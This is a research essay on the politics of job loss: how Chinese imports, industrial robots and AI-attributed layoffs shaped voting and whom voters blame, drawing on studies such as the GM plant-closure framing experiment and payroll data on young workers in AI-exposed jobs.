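Many political scientists doubt that trade had much to do with Trump's victory in 2016. *Anti-Globalization Sentiment* (Bisbee and Rosendorff 2024) summarizes their objections and then answers them. John Sides, Michael Tesler and Lynn Vavreck found little evidence that people who had lost from trade moved toward Trump in the industrial Midwest, and that racism and xenophobia predicted the shift far better. Diana Mutz argued that voters from traditionally dominant groups feared losing their status as the population changed, and that this explained more than the decline in manufacturing jobs.

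These explanations leave room for trade, because losing a factory can itself make people feel that their group is losing status. Baccini and Weymouth (2019), in *Gone For Good*, found that counties punished the president's party more for layoffs of white manufacturing workers in elections from 2008 to 2016, and they interpret the loss of factories as a threat to white voters' status. If so, a survey analysis that treats status and jobs as competing causes will attribute part of the effect of job losses to status. The NAFTA results fit this interpretation, since the voters who left the Democrats were disproportionately white and socially conservative.

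*People not Places* (Ansolabehere and Aviña, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the trade explanation. It combines 641,955 survey responses from 2006 to 2023 with data on the places where respondents lived, including the China exposure measure. People in exposed counties had almost the same views on trade, immigration and international cooperation as people elsewhere. Party and ideology predicted these views much better than exposure did. Ansolabehere and Aviña conclude that opinion has polarized along party lines and that local economic damage did not turn the public against globalization.

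This is a serious problem for any account in which imports changed opinions about trade across a whole county. It is less of a problem for the voting results, because people can change their vote without changing their opinions. A furniture worker who had always disliked imports might start voting on the issue when the local plant closed. Trade would have become more salient to him, but his survey answers would be the same.

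Bisbee and Rosendorff argue that county averages also hide the people most at risk. They looked at each person's industry and at how hard it would be to find similar work nearby, because imports threaten workers with unusual skills more than those who could easily take another job. Import competition in a person's industry reduced support for NAFTA by about 3 percent overall, but by about 10 percentage points among people whose jobs were hardest to replace. The threat of job loss can therefore affect opinions, though these results do not show how many votes it moved.

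Another objection is that the effect on voters was small. In counties at the 75th percentile of exposure, one more voter in a hundred switched from the Democrats to the Republicans than in counties at the 25th percentile. Autor and colleagues reply that, by their calculations, if imports from China had grown half as much between 2000 and 2014, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency.

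But Trump won each of those states by less than a point, so trade could have decided the election, as could almost anything else that moved a point of the vote. The calculation also assumes that imports affected the result only through local votes.

Autor and colleagues suggest that trade may have had unusually strong political effects because its damage was concentrated in particular towns and among men without much education, for whom factory work had paid well. Technological change has affected jobs in wealthy cities full of professionals as well as in factory towns. If job losses from AI follow that broader pattern, fewer places will have a closed plant that everybody knows about, and fewer than one extra voter in a hundred may change sides.

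## The General Motors plant closures of 2018: who is blamed for a layoff

Even people who live far from a car plant may hear about its closure, so plant closures are a good way to study whom voters blame for a harm separately from whether they notice it. On November 26, 2018, General Motors (GM) announced plans to close five plants in the United States and Canada. The company expected to cut 2,900 jobs in Oshawa, Ontario, and 3,805 in Ohio, Michigan and Maryland. American private employers shed 6.9 million jobs that quarter and added 7.7 million, so the closures hardly affected the national economy, but they mattered politically because President Trump had promised to prevent them.

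### Competing explanations

*Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger 2024) describes how each side tried to shift the blame. Early in his presidency, Trump had claimed credit for stopping the furnace maker Carrier from moving production from Indiana to Mexico. In 2017 he told a rally in Youngstown, Ohio, near GM's Lordstown plant, "Don't move. Don't sell your house."

After GM's announcement, Trump blamed the company and its chief executive, Mary Barra. Barra said the closures were a response to market conditions and customer preferences. Trump later tweeted that she had privately blamed the autoworkers' union. Union leaders accused GM of putting profits before workers who had made concessions to help it through bankruptcy. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, said Trump had failed to negotiate a strong enough replacement for NAFTA, and some industry experts pointed to the cost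 of Trump's tariffs. In Canada, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told Barra of his "deep disappointment", while newspapers criticized GM, Trudeau's government and the Conservatives who had helped bail the company out a decade earlier.

Brutger and Guisinger also examined newspaper articles from the 100 days after the Lordstown and Oshawa plants closed. More than 89 percent blamed the government, GM or market forces, and many blamed more than one. They blamed market forces most often. About a quarter of the articles in each country blamed the government, usually for its trade policy, but journalists disagreed about what the government had done wrong. In the United States, 8 percent of articles blamed lower tariffs for letting in foreign competition, and 9 percent blamed higher tariffs for raising GM's costs.

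### Changing the explanation in a news story

In the summer of 2020, Brutger and Guisinger tested whether such explanations affect whom people blame. They showed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians a news story about the closures. Everyone read that GM would save $6 billion and that at least 1,500 people would lose their jobs at each plant. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else also read one of four explanations, chosen at random, which Brutger and Guisinger based on real coverage:

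- **Market change:** Consumers "are abandoning traditional passenger cars", and GM plans to invest in electric and self-driving vehicles.
- **Tariff costs:** New American tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum "have increased material costs for some U.S. industries".
- **Foreign competition:** "Lowered tariffs as part of international trade agreements" have become a key challenge, and sales of foreign cars have risen.
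- **Pandemic:** A global recession and weaker demand could mean that GM sells millions fewer vehicles.

The explanations had similar endings, such as "GM faces many challenges, and higher tariffs on materials don't help" for the one about tariff costs. Respondents then chose the statement closest to their own view of why the factories were closing: "Government policies failed", "General Motors management failed" or "Other reasons".

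The table adds the measured effects to the control group's answers:

| Explanation | Blamed government | Blamed GM | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| Tariff costs | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Foreign competition | 34% | 44% | 22% |
| Pandemic | 18% | 39% | 43% |

The market explanation did not significantly reduce blame on GM. The pandemic explanation reduced blame on GM without increasing blame on the government. Only the two tariff explanations shifted blame to the government, even though they were critical of opposite policies. Both included a specific government action that readers could connect to the closures.

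If rₜ, the government's share of responsibility in the formula for the incumbent's vote, rose in proportion to the number of people who mainly blamed the government, the incumbent would lose about two and a half times as many votes from the same closure under the tariff-cost explanation. But the experiment didn't measure votes, and respondents could choose only one culprit, so someone who held GM 60 percent responsible and the government 40 percent would count as blaming GM alone.

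The question also did not specify which government had failed. Canadians who read about tariff costs learned that the United States had imposed the tariffs, so some of those who chose "Government policies failed" may have meant the American government, which Canadian voters cannot punish at the polls.

Most differences between groups of readers were small. The 37 percent who had followed the story in the news generally responded less to the explanations, but for most explanations the difference was not statistically significant. Education made little difference. American conservatives, but not Canadian ones, were less willing than liberals to blame the government for tariff costs, probably because the tariffs were Trump's.

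### Support for benefits did not change

Brutger and Guisinger expected that people who blamed the company would see the closures as GM's problem and want less help from the government. They asked whether laid-off GM workers should get unemployment benefits, wage supplements, retraining or education. None of the explanations significantly changed the answers in either country. Support for these programs was already high, and the pandemic may have raised it, though they note that earlier research found a similar pattern.

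Opinions on trade did change a little. The share of people who favored reducing trade barriers fell by 3 percentage points among those who read about foreign competition and rose by 5 points among those who read about tariff costs. Brutger and Guisinger suggest that the effects of many such stories could add up over time, which is plausible, but their experiment tested only one.

Politicians who fear blame for a factory closure therefore have a reason to announce a trade measure. News coverage can build support for such a measure but seems to do little to build support for unemployment benefits. This may be another reason tariffs won votes and Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire. But the pattern may not hold everywhere, since Brutger and Guisinger cite a European experiment in which politicians gained support by advocating redistribution during hard times.

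### Party loyalty and job titles

Voters often assign blame according to party. In *Is the Government to Blame?*, Tilley and Hobolt used survey experiments to separate how well people think things are going from whom they hold responsible. They found that party loyalty had pervasive effects on judgments of responsibility and somewhat weaker effects on judgments of performance. Loyal voters may thus admit that layoffs are rising and still deny that their party is responsible.

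Better information can reduce this bias. Malhotra and Kuo (2006), in *Assigning Blame*, surveyed 397 American adults in May 2006, nine months after Hurricane Katrina. Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Each respondent saw the officials' parties, their job titles, or both. Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party. When people saw job titles, they based blame more on each official's duties.

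That is encouraging, but the researchers had already done the hard part by identifying seven officials and their jobs. Someone reading a story about layoffs has to work out for herself which officials could have done anything about them.

### Governments that voters can identify

Political institutions affect how hard it is for voters to know whom to blame. Researchers had long found that the economy influenced elections in some countries and years but not in others. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, argued that part of the reason is clarity of responsibility, and tested this on 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies. Their index of clarity covered five features: whether governing parties vote together, whether the opposition shares control of committees, whether the opposition is strong in a second chamber, and whether minority or coalition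 governments are common. According to the summary in Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000), *Is ‘Clarity of Responsibility’ Important for Economic Voting?*, voters held governing parties responsible for the economy where clarity was high but not where it was low.

Voters who blame the government also need a viable alternative to vote for. *Divided We Fall* (2009) examines 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997. Governments lost votes over unemployment only where clarity of responsibility was high, and generally only where the opposition wasn't split among many parties. Ireland met both conditions in 1987, when unemployment was 16.8 percent. The government's estimated loss was 0.56 points of the vote for each point of unemployment, or about 9.4 points in all. It actually lost 15.1 points. If clarity had been low, the estimated effect of unemployment would not have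 been distinguishable from zero.

Later tests have been less consistent. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, criticized the usual practice of analyzing high-clarity and low-clarity elections separately. When they pooled many elections, institutions did not significantly change the effect of economic growth on the vote. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci, in *Clarity of responsibility*, used surveys from 27 European countries and found that formal rules had no direct effect, but that voters held governments more accountable when the government was cohesive and easy to identify. The division of power between national and local government may also matter, according to *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity*.

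A Danish reform provides a cleaner test than comparisons between countries, which differ in many other ways. It gave 14 mayors more power over unemployment services and left the other 84 municipalities as they were. *Power Reveals* (Larsen 2017) compared the two groups using a survey from the 2009 local elections. In the 14 municipalities, support for the mayor depended more on how good people thought those services were. The effect was specific to the services the reform covered, so voters seem to have noticed which powers their mayor had gained.

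This research suggests that voters could more easily assign responsibility for AI policy if one party or office clearly controlled it. In the United States, different parties can control Congress and the White House, and each can blame the other if they fail to agree on help for displaced workers.

When voters struggle to tell who is responsible, clear differences between the parties may partly make up for it. Nascimento da Silva's *Clarity of Alternatives*, a study of 100 election surveys from 41 democracies, found that the economy affected votes more when people saw clear policy differences between parties. The effect of these differences was largest where responsibility was hardest to assign.

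### Are workers replaced by technology at fault?

People also consider whether workers are at fault for losing their jobs. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) described a hypothetical worker to a nationally representative sample of Americans, randomly varying whether technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker had replaced him. Respondents considered him less at fault if technology or a foreign worker had replaced him than if a domestic worker had. These judgments of fault helped explain whether respondents supported unemployment benefits for him.

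One possible reason support for benefits did not change in the GM experiment is that people decide who deserves help by asking whether the worker is at fault. The news stories shifted blame among the company, the government and outside forces, but none of them suggested that the autoworkers had done anything wrong.

The finding by Werfel and colleagues is good news for workers displaced by AI, but many of those workers may have university degrees, which could count against them. Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,916 Americans and found that respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to choose an unemployed worker for more generous income support if the worker had a degree. The effect was larger among respondents who thought graduates would find another job more easily. A laid-off software developer might therefore get sympathy for losing his job to a machine but still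 get less support than a laid-off driver.

### When a layoff notice says "AI"

American employers cited AI as the reason for 31 percent of the job cuts they announced in June 2026, according to Forkast (2026). The GM experiment did not test this explanation, but it offers some clues about who would receive less blame when employers give it.

The government would probably benefit most when an employer blames a layoff on AI. Like the pandemic explanation, which left blame on the government unchanged, this gives readers a cause that does not involve a government decision. The company might benefit less. Readers blamed GM less when they read about a pandemic it had not caused, but their blame hardly fell when they read that it was shifting investment to electric and self-driving cars. Replacing staff with software is also a choice by management. Companies still have a reason to cite AI, because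 adopting new technology makes them look more competent to investors than losing customers does.

A political opponent could undo the government's advantage by tying the layoffs to a specific policy decision. If Congress had passed a tax break for companies that buy AI software, a story that mentioned it would resemble the stories about tariffs. Inaction is harder to tie to layoffs, but voters may not excuse it entirely. In a March 2026 poll, 79 percent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses (Blue Rose Research 2026).

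To assign responsibility fairly, a voter would need to know whether AI was doing the laid-off workers' jobs or whether the company would have cut them anyway. The company's managers know far more about this than she does. She would also need to know whether a different policy would have saved the jobs, which officials had the power to adopt it, and whether their opponents would have done so.

Few voters are likely to know all this. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation. Many were still pessimistic about the effects on jobs and wanted the government to act. Such voters may depend heavily on the explanation they get from the news. In the GM experiment, a few sentences about tariff costs raised the share of people who mainly blamed the government from 18 to 45 percent.

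## Industrial robots and the blame that went elsewhere

Factory owners were replacing workers with machines long before AI could do office work. Between 1987 and 2018, American manufacturers almost doubled their output while cutting about 30 percent of their jobs. Much of the research on this change looks at industrial robots, which work without a human operator and can switch between tasks such as welding, assembly and packaging. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that each additional robot in the United States reduced employment by 5.6 workers.

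Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI. Jobs were lost to them, and voting changed in the places that lost those jobs, but few voters named machines as the cause.

### Robots and the 2016 presidential election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested whether robots helped elect Donald Trump. They estimated the growth in robot use in each area from its mix of industries and the growth in robots per thousand workers in 19 industries between 2011 and 2015. Other researchers had used this method to study Chinese imports. They then compared the estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

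Counties where robot use grew faster moved further toward Trump. Robot use grew by an estimated 0.33 robots per thousand workers in a county at the 25th percentile and 0.99 in one at the 75th. Before adjusting for other factors, that difference was associated with an extra 1.3 points for Trump. The association fell to about 0.4 points when Frey and colleagues controlled for education, age, race, Chinese imports and other factors, and compared only counties in the same state. The average county moved 5.9 points toward the Republicans, so most of the swing had other causes.

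Some areas may have adopted robots and turned to Trump because of a third factor, such as a struggling local industry. To reduce this problem, Frey and colleagues predicted each area's robot growth from the industries it had in 1980, which recent events could not have changed. The predicted difference between the two counties then rose to about 0.9 points. They also tried using robot adoption in ten European countries, much as research on Chinese imports had used China's exports to other rich countries. With all the controls included, that estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

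Frey and colleagues used the estimate based on 1980 industries to calculate what would have happened if robot use had grown less. The table gives Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton in percentage points. The last column repeats the 95 percent calculation with the smaller estimate, which doesn't use 1980 industries.

| State | Actual result | 10% less robot growth | 75% less | 95% less | 95% less, smaller estimate |
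|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 | −1.4 |
| Wisconsin | +0.76 | +0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 | +0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | +0.72 | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.4 |

Michigan is the easiest state to flip because Trump barely won it and it has many factories that use robots. The calculation implies that Michigan added about 1.6 robots per thousand workers, twice the average for all counties. If that increase had been 10 percent smaller, Trump would have lost 1.309 × 0.16 = 0.21 points of the vote and Clinton would have gained the same amount, enough to reverse his lead.

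But Clinton needed all three states to win the presidency. On the larger estimate, she would have won Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point, and only if robots had almost stopped spreading. On the smaller estimate, she would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. Robots probably brought Trump some votes, but the evidence that they made him president is weak.

As with Chinese imports, the shift in 2016 could mean either that voters were punishing the Democrats in office or that they were drawn to Trump, who barely mentioned technology during the campaign.

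### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, it estimates which jobs a person with their education and background would probably have held in their region before robots spread. It then combines this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the voter's country was adopting robots. Using current jobs would miss some of the people robots had affected, since a welder who lost his job to a robot and now cleans offices would count as safe.

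People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. The gap is large because these parties averaged about 5 percent support in the sample. In northern France in 2002, where exposure varied more from person to person, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

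The result held when Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status. But education and background are part of their exposure measure and also affect votes directly, so the size of the gap depends on how well the analysis separates those direct effects from the effect of robot exposure. District election results from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016 also show more support for nationalist and radical-right parties where robot use grew faster.

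The radical left also gained from automation, but much less. The decline of trade unions may have contributed to these political effects, and PsyPost reports that the researchers were collecting data on union membership to test this. Brookings reports that economic uncertainty explains up to a third of the rise of extremism in Europe, and that automation accounts for only part of that third.

### Workers who gain from technology reward the government

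Robots work mostly in factories, while computers and software have changed nearly every workplace, often benefiting the people who use them. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed about 61,000 people in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2017. They measured each industry's computing equipment and software per worker, and compared the same person's pay and politics in years when that amount was higher or lower.

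An extra £1,000 of digital equipment per worker raised a graduate's net pay by about £768 a year and cut the pay of someone with no qualifications by £312. People with at least an upper-secondary education, about 61 percent of the sample in 2015, gained on average. Among graduates, support for the governing party rose by about 1.5 points and support for the Conservatives by about 0.6 points. Less educated workers did not reward the government. People with no qualifications seemed to move toward the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, but they were only about 4 percent of the sample and the estimate is very imprecise.

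Gallego and colleagues note that voters can react in this way without connecting anything to technology. A graduate whose pay rises feels satisfied and gives the government some credit, even if the cause was new software that the government had nothing to do with.

These results probably understate the harm, because they come from people who stayed in the same industry and leave out anyone who lost a job and left the workforce. In Britain, however, employers cut routine jobs mainly by hiring fewer newcomers and not replacing people who retired, rather than by laying people off. That would explain why Gallego and colleagues found so little unemployment. It also means that many of those who lost out were young people who never got those jobs, and a study of existing workers would miss them.

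### Opposition to trade and immigration among workers at risk

If workers blame imports and immigrants for harm that machines cause, then the workers whose jobs machines threaten most should be the most hostile to both. The 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, can be used to test this because respondents described their work in their own words. Frey and Michael Osborne had already estimated how easily computers could take over each of about 700 occupations, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Matching the descriptions to these scores allows a comparison of more than 2,200 workers at different levels of risk.

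Workers with higher scores were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favor of reducing immigration, after accounting for education, income, age, party, nationalism, attitudes toward other ethnic groups and the level of imports in a worker's industry. Moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1 raised the odds of a more restrictive answer by 46 percent for immigration and 36 percent for trade (coefficients of 0.38 and 0.31 on a log-odds scale).

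If half of the workers with a score of 0 wanted less immigration, the estimate implies that about 59 percent of similar workers with a score of 1 would too. Few real comparisons involve a gap that large. A worker with a score of 0.7 would be about 4 percentage points more likely to want less immigration than a similar worker with a score of 0.3.

Workers at risk did not turn against technology in the same way. They were no more likely than others to want cuts in federal spending on science and technology, although this is a crude test because few people would connect a research grant with a machine at work. When the survey asked what the country's most important problem was, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

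People are more likely to mention machines when a survey lists them as a reason for job loss. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work. Given a list of reasons, 35 percent said technology replacing jobs was a reason they weren't working, compared with 32 percent for jobs going overseas. Many people therefore knew that machines could replace them, but this didn't come to mind when they thought about politics.

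### Experiments that tell people about machines

In three experiments described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about the jobs that automation was likely to eliminate. They took in the information, since it changed how large a threat they thought automation was. But it didn't change their views on trade or immigration, or increase their support for retraining programs, so hostility to trade probably doesn't come from a simple mistake about what is destroying jobs.

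Zhang concluded that economic anxiety may not be the main reason for supporting Trump and that people may feel threatened by outsiders such as immigrants and foreign workers. Her results could also have arisen because one message about automation is unlikely to undo years of hearing that imports close factories.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested a different kind of message on 2,977 Americans. Each read a news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its workers. One group read nothing about the cause, while others read that the company would automate part of its production. Mentioning automation did not increase support for helping workers, taxing or regulating companies, or limiting trade and immigration. Respondents who read about automation were slightly more likely to say that the government should help, but the difference could easily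 be chance.

Ladreit found that people did not want more help for workers when machines caused the layoffs than they did after any other layoff. This does not mean they were indifferent. Among people who read about layoffs with no stated cause, almost 75 percent already supported retraining and financial help, and 84 percent thought companies should help the workers.

In an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020), people read about job losses at a manufacturing company. In some versions the cause was trade, and in others it was automation. A comparison group read about no job losses. Ladreit reports that the trade stories produced strong demand for protection from imports, while the automation stories had relatively small effects on support for either protection or payments to workers. The trade stories also reduced support for compensating the people who lost their jobs.

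The experiments show that the cause of a job loss matters a great deal when that cause is foreign. People were generally calm about machines, but in a separate experiment by Wu, which Ladreit summarizes, a story about automation made people more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. It did not change average views on trade or immigration.

### Does the pattern show mistaken blame?

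The 2016 survey result shows that workers whose jobs are easy to automate dislike trade and immigration more than other workers do, but not that this is because they misunderstand what threatens their jobs. The automation scores also describe what computers might do in future decades, not harm that workers have already suffered.

A machine operator may face competition from both robots and foreign factories, and a company under pressure from imports may buy robots to survive. The operator could understand this and still oppose trade agreements, because the government can change a tariff more easily than it can stop a company from buying robots.

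Limiting the comparison to people in jobs that face little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, reduces this problem. In that group, those at higher risk of automation were still more opposed to trade, and the link was about as strong as among all workers or stronger. This is the survey's best evidence of misattribution. The evidence is weaker for immigration, because a restaurant server may well compete with immigrants for work.

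Another test looks at people who were unemployed or had left the workforce. Those whose last job was in a heavily automated occupation were more hostile to both trade and immigration. Some of them may have lost their jobs to automation, but the survey did not record why they had stopped working. Among people who still had work, those in heavily automated occupations were, if anything, friendlier to trade than others, perhaps because they were the ones who had learned to use the machines.

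Ladreit offers more direct evidence. Among respondents who read about layoffs with no stated cause, those who said a robot had replaced them were much more supportive of tariffs and immigration limits than the rest. Among those who read that machines had caused the layoffs, this gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Ladreit infers that mistaken beliefs about the cause had driven some of the support for these policies.

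There are two reasons to doubt this. The gap on immigration fell from 0.42 to 0.16 standard deviations, but both figures are uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance. And people who say a robot replaced them already know what happened to their job, so if they still want tariffs, ignorance of the cause can't be the whole reason. They may have assumed the company in the story was moving abroad, or they may want the government to do something for people like them.

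Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* that many voters are economic nationalists, who want their country to depend as little as possible on others. Imports destroy jobs and make the country more dependent. Machines also destroy jobs, but in the United States they help an industry in which American companies lead the world. Chaudoin and Mangini therefore reject the idea that voters are confused, since an economic nationalist can understand that robots take jobs and still want to restrict only imports.

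They tested this with a news story about layoffs at a car plant. The story varied whether machines or other workers took the jobs, and whether those machines or workers were American or foreign. When the machines were American, people leaned more toward compensating workers and less toward restrictions than when the jobs went to foreign workers. People leaned more toward restrictions when the machines were foreign than when they were American.

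Hostility to trade and immigration appears even among workers whom trade hardly affects, so misattribution probably explains part of it. But Zhang's experiments suggest that the misattribution is not a simple factual error, and none of this research compares workers' beliefs about why they lost a job with their employer's records. The safest conclusion is that machines make people more insecure, and that insecure people turn to the remedies they already prefer or hear about most.

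### Why machines escaped the blame

One explanation is that foreigners are easier to blame than machines. When a factory moves abroad, it leaves an empty building, and foreign workers seem to have taken the jobs. A company that installs robots may keep the plant open and let its workforce shrink over several years. The car plant experiment supports this explanation, because changing only the nationality of the machines or the workers changed people's attitudes. It also suggests that workers might be quicker to blame AI from a Chinese company than the same product from a company in California.

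Many people also see technological change as fair, or at least as nobody's fault. In Ladreit's experiment, 35.7 percent of those who read about layoffs with no stated cause said companies are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost. The automation story raised that figure by 4.2 points and made people more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own. People who expect machines to take other people's jobs have little reason to make it a voting issue.

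Machines also bring benefits that people enjoy. In 2011, only 6.9 percent of Americans said that more emphasis on developing technology would be a bad thing. Workers have often accepted new equipment because they feared their company would otherwise lose business. The US Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1983 that unions usually accepted new technology and tended to drop their opposition when members were protected or compensated.

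But this attitude is not a fixed part of human nature. Between 1811 and 1813, English workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that were destroying their trades, and others petitioned Parliament against them. Most of these workers could not vote. They had good reason to be angry, since British output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages grew by 14 percent. A weaver had little doubt about what had ruined him, because the power loom made the same cloth he did.

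Many Americans today are also uneasy about machines. Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs companies can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. In the same year, 85 percent favored restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Because such large majorities supported limits, the belief that technology is fair cannot explain why so few politicians proposed them.

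Politicians mattered more, because they gave voters a different explanation. By April 2020, Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29, according to Chaudoin and Mangini. His senior advisers denied that automation had contributed to the decline of manufacturing. Clinton was the only major candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem, and her campaign website mentioned it six times during the election cycle.

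The remedies that politicians could offer help explain why they blamed trade and immigration rather than robots. A candidate who blames trade can promise a tariff, and one who blames immigration can promise a wall. A candidate who blames robots has to explain why a company should not use a better machine, or ask for taxes to help the workers the machine replaces. Like some readers in the General Motors experiment, voters in 2016 were told that trade policy had closed factories. They heard this for more than a year and heard almost nothing about machines.

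### Pressure for tariffs, little for technology policy

The votes that shifted because of robots pressed governments to change the wrong policies. If a worker who lost out to a machine votes against the government over a trade agreement, the next government learns to change trade policy. Trump raised tariffs and restricted immigration, but neither policy dealt with robots. A tariff can also give a factory owner a reason to build an automated plant at home.

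British parties also paid little attention to the subject. Gallego and colleagues found that Labour's most recent manifesto hardly discussed digital technology, while the Conservatives mentioned it more often but almost always as an opportunity. Workers who gained from technology became less supportive of government intervention in the economy, and surprisingly, workers with no qualifications, who lost from it, did too. A government that wanted to tax the gains and help the losers therefore could not count on either group to demand it.

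Colantone is more hopeful about what governments could do. He points out that import competition has ruined whole industrial districts, while companies that adopt robots are usually successful, so there is money for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies. Whether governments use it depends on voters or parties asking for it. In the places robots affected most, more voters turned to parties that promised to control borders.

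## AI and jobs, 2023 to 2026: what happened and whom people blame

Hardly anyone mentioned automation when the 2016 election survey asked Americans about the country's most important problem. Ten years later, many believe that people are already losing jobs to AI. The employment data show a narrower harm, mainly to young people trying to get hired.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Some of the best data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

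They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed group of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

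The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and partly because more young people left or lost their jobs. It was widest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap narrows when they account for the education an occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it.

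Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In one of their sources, which covers private employers by industry and state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13 percent in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025 and rose by about 9 percent in others. Some of that difference could come from the general decline of particular industries, so they subtracted the corresponding difference for workers aged 35 to 44, which left a relative fall of about 16 percent for the young.

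The same calculation gives falls of 15 to 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Young people seem to lose ground in these industries whenever employers stop hiring, whatever the reason. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but recently their employment seems to have held up. Meng and Chen's other source, the government's monthly household survey, shows a relative fall of 12 percent by one method and only 2 percent by another, and the smaller fall could be chance.

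Unemployment figures are also mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs any faster. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) finds no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

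Both findings can be true, because a graduate who can't get work as a junior analyst may take a job in a shop and so not count as unemployed.

The largest and roughest estimate of missing jobs comes from a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 percent, than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*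 (2026).

European research, which Meng and Chen summarize, gives more reasons for caution. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline among early-career workers that they could tie to AI adoption. In France, employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in jobs highly exposed to AI, but also ended fewer of those contracts. Researchers in Sweden point out that seniority rules give employers a reason to cut their newest workers first, so an age gap alone doesn't prove that technology replaced workers.

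There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young workers has slowed in jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI caused most of the slowdown. Slower hiring is also the kind of harm that voters have most trouble noticing.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoffs get far more attention. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That was 21 percent of all announced cuts, compared with about 5 percent the year before.

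AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 692,510 announced cuts for the 11 months, down 41 percent from 2025. Government cuts fell by 92 percent. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are also few compared with the millions of jobs that private employers shed in an ordinary quarter.

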